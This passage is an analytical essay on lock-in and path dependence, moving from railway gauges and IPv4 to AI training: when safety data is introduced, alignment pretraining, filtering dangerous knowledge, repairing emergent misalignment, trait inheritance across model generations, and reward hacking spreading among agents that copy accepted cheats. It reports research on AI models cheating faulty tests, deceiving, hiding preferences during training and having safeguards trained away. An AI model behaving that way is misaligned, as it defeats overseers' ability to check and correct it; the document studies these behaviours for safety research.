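The internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, had made a similar change much faster. On 1 January 1983, the managers of this research network, funded by the US Defense Department, required its computers to move to the protocols that include IPv4. Some sites took a few more months. The network had only a few hundred computers, and one authority could disconnect those that did not comply.

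### What made late correction cheaper

A central authority matters most when nobody gains by switching alone. The Swedish parliament could set a date for every driver to switch, and the southern railways' cartel could do much the same for its members, but nobody can set a date for the whole internet. But authority is not enough if those who hold it prefer to wait, as Swedish politicians did for decades. It can also protect the old arrangement, as the law did for the owners of Britain's coal wagons.

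Compatibility between old and new systems lets people keep using what they already have. Swedish motorists kept their cars, and the Great Western's third rail let it run both kinds of train. But making the old system easier to keep using can also slow the change. The Great Western ran two gauges for decades, and sharing addresses has prolonged the use of IPv4. Compatibility is therefore most useful when a date is set for closing the old system, as it was in Sweden but has not been for IPv4.

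The number of people who have to act to correct a mistake usually grows as a technology spreads. This is the strongest reason in these cases for acting early, and it helps explain why Sweden's bill rose so steeply. It is also why a few CFC makers were easier to regulate than the builders, manufacturers and property owners who used asbestos.

Waiting can be worthwhile because substitutes often improve with time, but only if somebody is working on them. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, mostly stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when new American rules began to look unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, when an international agreement looked likely.

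## Inside one AI model: whether early training outweighs later training

A developer that wants to change an AI model before releasing it faces none of the coordination problems of a railway or the internet, because it controls every stage of training and can change the data for the next stage without anyone else's agreement. If late correction is still hard, the difficulty must come from the training itself.

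Even if early training leaves traces that later training cannot remove, it doesn't follow that developers should start shaping a model's behaviour as soon as possible. People who favour acting early often combine the two claims, but a measure introduced late may work just as well, and an early mistake would leave a permanent trace too.

### Whether training is path dependent

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) asked how much a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training. If path dependence is high, what a model learns early affects what it learns next, and small changes to training can produce models that behave differently in new situations. Different runs end with much the same model if path dependence is low, because late training replaces clumsy early solutions with better ones. In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger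 considers the chance that a model becomes deceptive in each case.

High path dependence would help a developer who tests early. If a half-trained model already has the important properties of the final one, the developer can examine it while it is still fairly simple. But Hebbar and Hubinger describe a case in which two outcomes look stable for most of training, until a new component develops near the end and removes the difference between them. Someone who tested the model just before then would wrongly expect the result to last.

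If training has a few distinct and stable outcomes, they write, an intervention will either fade almost completely or permanently move the model to another outcome. Similarly, in the model of Germany's airport hub, only a large shock can have a permanent effect.

Hebbar and Hubinger took no firm position. They divided the problem into eight questions, including whether runs with different random starting points differ, whether circuits (parts of the network that each do a particular job) survive if they form early, and whether early interventions change the final model. Readers replied to their post with evidence for both low and high path dependence. Language models of many sizes suddenly form "induction heads", components that help them continue a repeated pattern, at about the same point in training, which suggests low path dependence. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from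 rewards for its own attempts, runs that differ only in their random numbers often give quite different results, which suggests high path dependence.

The contrast may come from how pretraining and reinforcement learning supply training data. In ordinary pretraining, the developer fixes the text in advance, so the model's behaviour doesn't affect what it is trained on next. In reinforcement learning, a model that happens to try something early and earns a reward becomes more likely to try it again, much as drawing a red ball from a Pólya urn makes the next red ball more likely. Path dependence may therefore be a property of particular training methods, and one reader suggested that developers could choose a method partly based on how much path dependence they want.

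Early deprivation can do lasting damage to some neural networks. In biology, a "critical period" is the early stretch when an animal needs normal input to develop a sense properly. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect by training image classifiers on blurred pictures and then switching to sharp ones. If the blurring went on for too long, the networks never became as accurate as those trained on sharp pictures from the start, even after much more training. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm, probably because they still contain all the fine detail. The experiments tested a skill, so they don't show whether early training has lasting effects on a disposition such as honesty.

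### Starting safety training at different times

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly by training language models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on 600 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Their safety material included harmful web pages that another model rewrote to explain the danger, and examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. In one version, they also scattered a special tag through harmful text to mark it as potentially unsafe.

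They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, 60% of the way through, or not at all. Until then, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe, and the model that never received the material trained on such text throughout. The delayed models therefore also began with a safety measure, but a cruder one.

The best time to start depended on the decoding method, which is the rule for picking the next token from the probabilities a language model assigns to all possible tokens. With an ordinary method that picks at random among the ten most likely tokens, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied with the fewest harmful requests, both before and after post-training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe right after pretraining.

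The researchers then trained the models further on school mathematics problems. This can weaken a model's safety habits even though the problems are harmless. After this training, starting at about 20% gave the best results with ordinary decoding.

The other decoding method, SafeBeam, uses the tags. It develops ten continuations at once and discards the half for which the model gives the unsafe tag the highest probability. With SafeBeam, the model that had received the safety material from the start was the safest, both before and after the mathematics training. That model had trained with the tags for longest, and a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more easily using its internal activity. But against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, SafeBeam worked better with the models that had started at 20% or 60%.

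Starting early had no obvious downside. Average scores on seven general tests were 37.2% for the model that started earliest, 36.7% and 35.6% for the models that started later, and 36.1% for the model that never received the material. With ordinary decoding, the models that started earlier were also slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can benefit from safety lessons, but they did not test this explanation. Models that started safety training later also received less safety material. A model that started 20% of the way through training had 480 billion tokens left, while one that started at 60% had 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety material did not consistently make models safer, so quantity cannot fully explain the results. But a later start also meant a longer phase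 of filtered text. If filtering and safety material both help, a mixture could work best even if their order makes no difference. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models on the same material in different orders.

In addition, every model that received the safety material kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. No model received it early and then trained without it for hundreds of billions of tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence about when to start including the material, at least for small models, but weak evidence about whether early exposure has lasting effects.

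### Teaching a model what AI is like

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour as an AI assistant depends on the text about AI in its training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including midtraining. For some models, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and behaved well or badly. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and stories.

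The test consisted of 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly give it the model's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which they had based on textbook chapters, to see whether any effect carried over to new situations. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action, the one contrary to what their developers wanted, at these rates:

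| What the model read about AI | Situations like those in the documents | Held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect persisted after post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

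The model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, early training can have a lasting effect opposite to its immediate one.

To test timing, Tice and colleagues also trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The late version used only about a tenth as many artificial documents. Before post-training, adding the documents late reduced misaligned choices more than adding them throughout.

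These results support the claim that traces can persist, but they give little reason to start early. Tice and colleagues describe the extra billion tokens as the last 1% of base training, though by token count it is closer to 0.2%. A developer that finds a fault in the documents can therefore repeat the late stage and the post-training after it without repeating the other 550 billion tokens. Adding the documents late also reduced general ability less than including them throughout. The model trained on ordinary text averaged 49% on seven tests, compared with 47% for the model given the documents late and 45% for the model given them throughout.

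Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so the two-point gap between 13.2% and 15.2% could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large differences, because other research they cite found that language-model training was surprisingly stable across random starting points. Random accidents may matter little in pretraining even though a developer's deliberate changes to the data matter a great deal.

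Each question also had only two answers, and choosing the better one is much easier than behaving well through a long task with access to tools. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily. Most importantly, its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test measured deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. The pretraining documents matched the test much more closely. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the same lesson works better before post-training than during it.

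### Why models slip back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) offers an explanation of why behaviour from pretraining returns. It compares this tendency, which it calls "elasticity", to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force. In the paper's mathematical model, a small amount of new training weakens the effect of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, so if the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety training data, the safe behaviour fades roughly 1,000 times as fast as the pretrained behaviour.

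In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model at different points in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced a lower prediction error in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is only indirect evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

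Ji and colleagues tested the pull more directly in another experiment by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest but deteriorated fastest, and ended up less safe than the others. Their decline slowed after the initial drop, as the theory predicts for a model that is already close to its pretrained behaviour. That drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest in these comparisons had only 7 billion parameters. The researchers did not follow any model through the whole of pretraining and alignment.

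In this theory, pretraining has a strong, lasting effect because it uses so much data, not because it comes first. The theory supports using more safety data but offers little guidance on when to use it. It also doesn't explain why, in Tice and colleagues' experiment, half a billion tokens of documents added late in training worked almost as well as eleven times as many tokens spread throughout training. Recent training apparently has more effect than the amount of data would suggest, at least until other training follows it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples.

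How much this fragility matters depends on who trains the model last. A company that runs a model on its own computers can finish with safety training and repeat it after any other change. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and train it further. The company can't correct those copies, so the model's safeguards have to survive training by people who want to remove them.

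### Knowledge that a model never acquires

Leaving dangerous information out of the training data is a promising safeguard for published models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biology that could be used in weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter, a list of keywords, removed 8 to 9% of the documents. A more selective version added a classifier to check the flagged documents, and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of other subjects.

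The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. In the same study, even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

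This seems to conflict with Sam and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on safe text was the least safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction between knowledge and propensities that may resolve the conflict. Precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot easily work the facts out. A model needs no special facts to become abusive or willing to help with harmful requests, and it may even have to encounter bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. The distinction also fits Tice and colleagues' result that good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI.

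Filtering did not stop a model from using the answer when the researchers gave it a passage containing it. Combining filtering with a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination withstood both further training and a supplied passage. The attack with 305 million tokens took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could do much more. Collecting suitable text might be the greater obstacle, since the study's much less dangerous dataset and tests had cost over $200,000 to create.

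Filtering has to continue throughout pretraining, so it is also not an early intervention in the usual sense. If a developer filtered only the first half of the data, the model could learn the same facts from the second half. But the developer does have to decide early, because nobody has found a reliable way to remove knowledge afterwards. Leaving out dangerous facts preserves the option of changing course. A developer can usually teach the model something it wrongly left out, but may have to repeat pretraining to remove something it wrongly included.

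### Repairing a finished model

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure computer code may start recommending crimes to people who ask how to make money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that this was easy to reverse. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then trained it on secure code. About 120 examples of secure code, 2% of the number of insecure ones, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

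The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some bad behaviours remained above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that the result applies to this type of misalignment and not to all bad behaviour.

This repair, which took little training, doesn't prove that late training can overcome early training. GPT-4o had already learned to behave well as an assistant from far more than 6,000 examples, so the repair may have worked mainly by returning it to that behaviour. A fault that developed during pretraining might be much harder to correct, because the model would have no good earlier state to return to.

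The bad behaviour also seems to draw on material from pretraining. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to characters such as a "toxic persona", and strengthening or weakening these patterns made misalignment more or less common. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the source of similar patterns in a million web documents from an open pretraining dataset, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. By adjusting one pattern at a time, they made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

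Early material can therefore remain in a model while later measures control whether it affects behaviour. How long the control lasts depends on the method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that completely blocking the relevant patterns kept misalignment from returning during a second pass through the bad data. In another study, a milder penalty had stopped working by the second pass. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

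Late repair can also work on faults that nobody introduced deliberately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information, in small published models. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the score and tried again. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

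Each search scored roughly 150 methods, using about 75 processor-hours of training in total. Pretraining one of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a similar processor. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of their methods used text the small model had written. This suggests that the models could often already produce the better behaviour, and that late training mainly made it more common.

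Chen and colleagues also tried a late repair on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released version scored 72%. This comparison probably makes the quick repair look better than it was, because Sonnet 5 chose the data by its effect on that kind of audit. The researchers also did not test whether any of their improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they didn't, a developer would have to repeat the repair or find a way to make it last.

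Easy repair is useful only for failures that somebody can detect and measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks whose results are hard to check, so people and AI agents could miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Late repair would also be less reliable if a model recognised that it was in training and hid its existing preferences to keep them.

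Better detection could let developers act early without guessing. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples, then measured how active the "toxic persona" pattern was. The pattern was noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but their tests of the model's answers found no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

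## What carries over when AI models are replaced

Retiring a model may remove a fault that its developer never managed to repair. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, about four months after releasing them. If models last only months, early choices, good or bad, should have little lasting effect, because the developer can choose again with the next model and will know more by then.

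This objection is correct for anything that exists only in a model's weights. But stored training data, customers' software and people's expectations can outlast the model, as the railway gauge outlasted the early locomotives.

How long a trait lasts depends on how much of it each new generation keeps, as well as on how often generations change. With invented retention rates, the share left after five years would be:

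| Share that each generation keeps | One generation a year | Three generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% |

Fast replacement quickly removes a trait that each generation passes on weakly, but has little effect on one that is copied almost completely. At three generations a year, a trait that keeps 90% of its strength each generation halves in a little over two years, while one that keeps 99% takes 23 years. Fast replacement can also make an unwanted trait grow faster. If each generation strengthened the trait by 5%, it would double in five years at three generations a year, but grow by only 28% at one generation a year.

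Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* in 2026. The essay describes four channels that could carry behaviour from one model to the next: training data that earlier models produced, the developer's procedures, the habits of users and programmers, and public expectations. Developers do not intend their present rules to govern distant models. OpenAI writes its behaviour specification for the next three months at most, and Anthropic expects to change its constitution for Claude in important ways. The essay warns that present behaviour could still carry over by default into models that are far more capable and do different work.

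### Learning from an earlier model's answers

Developers often have a model attempt many problems with checkable answers, then train the next model on the successful attempts. Experiments since 2025 show that this can pass on more than skill, even though the attempts were selected for correctness.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats too.

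A model can pick up tendencies from the reasoning written in its training data. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one faulty test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write code to fit the wrong answer. They kept only the 146 honest solutions and trained the model on them without that instruction. It then cheated more often than before. About a third of the honest solutions came with reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests, so the training probably made the model more likely to consider cheating. The effect of inherited data also depends on the model trained on it, since the same data reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot.

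Cloud's result may have little to do with how leading companies train their models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all of a model's weights were updated instead of a small add-on being trained. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, a model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% without it. Before training, the rate was 9%.

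Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found an effect with much more ordinary training data. They trained one version of a model to accept a risk of harm to people to get a job done, and another to avoid such risks. Both versions answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller "student" models on each version's correct answers. They then tested the students on scenarios where an agent had to choose between its task and people's safety. IBM's Granite model chose the safer action 52% of the time if it had learned from the cautious version and 28% if it had learned from the risk-accepting one. The difference remained when a third model reworded the answers before training.

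The result did not hold everywhere. With teachers from a second model family, Granite showed almost no effect. Tang and Yen also trained add-ons instead of whole models, so Nief and colleagues' objection may apply here too.

Later training made up for the harm-accepting teacher's influence but did not erase it. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the Granite student of that teacher chose the safer action 66% of the time. The student of an unmodified teacher chose it 45% of the time before the same training and 73% after.

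All these experimenters planted the trait or prompted for it, but *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines a case where nobody did. A coding model trained on recorded work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked up the full set of actions its teacher used. This is probably harmless, but a developer who checked only whether the code worked would not have noticed it.

### How fast an inherited trait fades

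Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured how much of a trained preference remained over ten generations of models. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it continue number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers that contained only numbers. That copy then produced the numbers used to train the next, and so on. The first model named owls in every test answer. Across three separate chains, its immediate successors named owls in 56% of answers on average, and the tenth generation in 21%. The original model named owls in none of its 300 answers.

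After the large first drop, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average, close to the middle row of the table above. But retention rose along the chain from about 86% to 93%, so assuming constant retention would overstate how quickly the trait fades. Ten generations were too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear.

These chains were more favourable to the trait than most would be. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of those models' answers passed the filter. In another chain, where very few answers passed, the trait died out. Every generation also began from the same original model, whereas a company may change its base model.

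The study is a reason to distrust simple tests of behaviour. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity had still shifted in the same direction as the first model's. When the researchers took the difference in activity between a tenth-generation model and the original and added it to the original's activity, the original began to mention owls, even without the system prompt.

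Traits seem to fade much more often than they grow stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained chains of models on their predecessors' output and found that traits mostly decayed or stayed constant. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own answers, and this growth vanished when each cycle restarted from the original model. So it matters whether a developer restarts post-training from a base model or continues from its last release.

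*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that more data can make initially weak traits visible, so a small trial may miss what a full training run passes on. Transfer between different model families was noisier.

Later models also learn from what people write about earlier ones. The experiments with artificial documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI suggest that such text can affect behaviour, although post-training weakens the effect. Forethought expects developers to correct directly inherited behaviours fairly easily when these are narrow and easy to notice, because developers can write training data to counter them. Broad attitudes would be harder to change, and a developer might not know they needed changing.

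### Company procedure

A behaviour specification usually represents an agreement among lawyers, engineers, managers and outside advisers, and a major rewrite means negotiating it again. Engineers may also have built their training methods around its general form. Forethought's examples of such a rewrite are Anthropic switching to a more rule-based specification, or OpenAI to a more character-based one. The existing specification has also been used in billions of conversations, so the company knows where it works badly, while a new one might fail in ways nobody has seen.

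The essay's reasons to expect small revisions are good, but they are based on how large organisations generally behave. The record so far is mixed. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of principles for Claude that it had published in 2023 with a much longer document that explains its reasoning. The old list had outlasted several generations of models, but the company was able to rewrite it when it wanted to.

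Delay is more harmful if models improve very quickly. A company under pressure might keep the current specification because it seems safe and nobody has time to reconsider it. AI could help rewrite it, but Forethought notes that people who suspected a model of working against them would be unwise to let it draft its successor's rules.

### Users and GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

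*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, found that 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as companionship. About 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Some people had carefully adapted their work to GPT-4o, then lost access to it without warning. Others objected mainly to having no choice, and one wrote that they didn't care whether the new model was smarter. The posts came from people who were already protesting, so they show why some users resisted but not how many did.

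OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates its popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, who had to select it themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions before the deadline.

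The users won six months, a short reprieve compared with the decades that QWERTY has lasted. But they also influenced what replaced GPT-4o. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it could retire the model because its successors now had improvements such as better support for creative work and more control over the model's personality. So some of what users valued in GPT-4o outlasted the model, because OpenAI adapted the new models to suit those users.

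Organisations create a similar pressure. OpenAI lets them use some older models for a limited time while they adapt their workflows (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*), and it kept GPT-4o available to programmers when it removed the model from ChatGPT. Programmers also build software around what a model will and won't do. A company that relies on a model to refuse plainly harmful requests would have to add its own filter if the next version stopped refusing them. Forethought compares such assumptions to web standards, which are hard to change because so many programs rely on them. This pressure comes only from existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not have begun.

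### Public expectations and AI character

People may come to treat familiar behaviour as a standard. If everyone knows that AI models do not favour the government or the company that made them, a model that did so would cause a scandal. Without that expectation, the same change might pass unnoticed. This argument rests on a hypothetical case, and Forethought itself calls the strength of the effect undetermined. The effect probably protects popular standards better than unpopular ones.

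In Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson think the public could settle into different expectations of an AI's character. They define character as the stable dispositions that affect how an AI handles ethically significant situations. People might expect AI to have ethical commitments and be horrified when it helps with something wrong, or they might see it as an extension of the user's will and expect it to help with anything legal. Companies would then build what people expected, and each new model would confirm the expectation. The public might similarly come to condemn or accept companies letting customers train away a model's ethical limits.

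The main counterargument is that the people who first write a model's character have little influence on later models, because competition and users' instructions will erase their early choices. Companies that don't give customers what they want lose them to companies that do, and laws apply to everyone. Customers may be able to choose a model's character themselves. Someone determined to misuse a model can ignore its objections, split the task into innocent-looking parts or retrain it.

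MacAskill and Davidson accept that these forces narrow the range, but argue that competition leaves room for differences that customers hardly notice. Constitutional crises are rare, for example, so companies can learn almost nothing from sales figures about how a model should behave in one. Users also often have no fixed aim, so someone who asks how to decide whom to vote for might be satisfied with several quite different kinds of help.

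An airline will move a badly placed hub if the location costs it enough. But if customers are nearly indifferent between two AI characters, a company has no such reason to replace the one it already uses, even if that one is much worse for everybody else. An early choice of character could therefore last and matter a great deal.

It is much less certain that the choice of character would last. If customers are nearly indifferent to an AI's character, the company loses little by changing it, so a new manager or a modest public campaign could bring about a change. The choice becomes locked in only if something makes it hard to change, such as a law or strong public expectations. MacAskill and Davidson give plausible reasons to expect such obstacles but don't measure them.

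### Cheating that spreads among agents

AI agents that work together can influence one another within minutes, which makes positive feedback easier to measure among them than in public opinion. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

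Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from a single sentence explaining what "accepted" meant. Once the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

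In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The shares of agents that cheated were:

| OpenAI model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

As in the Pólya urn, each cheat makes the next one more likely, but here the first has by far the largest effect. The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent pointed out in the team's chat the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record had already accepted. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats from the start, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

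Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The habit of cheating mostly ended when a new agent took over. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent continued with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models' weights never changed, so replacing the agents would achieve little if the new ones read the old record,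 while clearing the record might achieve a lot. It is not known whether the effect would last if accepted cheats entered a training set.

The experiments were narrow. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. But something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes false mathematical proofs that spread through a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found them. Influence is harder to measure in such incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents that found an unauthorised message board in 2026 were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

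Competition has evidently not made all companies' models behave alike, which is relevant to the dispute about AI character. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies used different tasks, so the reversal may not reflect a change in the models. It is still a reason to doubt that one company's models have a lasting advantage in honesty.

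### Chips, connections and cheaper switching

Chips and the software for programming them change more slowly than models. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2007, and programmers have built tools on it since. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years, long enough for 15 to 18 model generations at three a year. Developers therefore have good reason to design models for the chips they already have, much as typewriter makers adapted their machines to trained typists. But the lock-in is far from complete, since Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

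Connections between models and other software can also outlast the models. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A new model that supports the protocol can immediately use existing connections, whereas replacing the protocol with a better one would require both model makers and tool makers to switch. But lock-in to a shared protocol can reduce lock-in to any particular model, because the protocol makes it easier to replace one company's model with another's.

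AI is making it easier to move software from one system to another. In January 2026 a programmer reported that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had converted a program's CUDA code to run on AMD's chips in about half an hour. This was a fairly easy case, because AMD had designed its software to resemble CUDA. A month later Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, announced that he had translated part of the browser into another programming language with the help of AI tools. The translation produced about 25,000 lines of code and took two weeks. Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand.

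Cheaper translation reduces switching costs most when one organisation controls the whole system. It can also produce converters between rival standards, but it helps much less when many organisations have to change together, as with internet addresses. Kling could also check that the new code produced exactly the same output as the old. A business that replaces one AI model with another has no comparable test of the new model's tone or judgement, so it may not discover what its staff and customers relied on until after the switch.

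## Whether some AI decisions could become permanent, and what to do now

A business that chooses the wrong AI model can switch to another, and Sweden switched to driving on the right after generations on the left. But some researchers think advanced AI could make the effects of a few decisions last as long as civilisation does. Nobody could correct such a decision afterwards, so anyone who wanted to influence the outcome would have to act before it was made.

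### What lock-in means over the long run

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by how predictable the future is. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Predictability is judged from the position of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours.

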